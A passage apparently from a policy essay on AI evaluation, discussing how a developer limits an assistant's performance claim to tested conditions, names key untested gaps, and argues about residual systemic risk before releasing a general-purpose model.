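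The developer can respond by listing what it did test and limiting its claim to those conditions. A claim such as "The assistant handles 90% of typed English requests from home customers properly, in version 3 with its current tools" doesn't require a complete list of untested conditions, because anything outside the description is untested by default. The developer then needs to name only the gaps that matter most, such as common uses, conditions that could lead to severe harm, and conditions that customers are likely to assume it tested. An outside reviewer should check this selection, as with the choice of settings to test.

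This reply works well for a buyer. A company with English-speaking home customers can rely on the claim, and one with Spanish-speaking customers can ask for more evidence. It works less well for a developer deciding whether to release a general-purpose model, because people will use the model far outside the listed conditions. The Code requires the overall systemic risk to be acceptable, not only the risk in the tested conditions. The developer therefore needs at least a rough argument about the remaining uses, with a safety margin that reflects how rough the argument is. If it can't provide one, it can limit access to the users and tools it has tested, but only until it publishes the weights.
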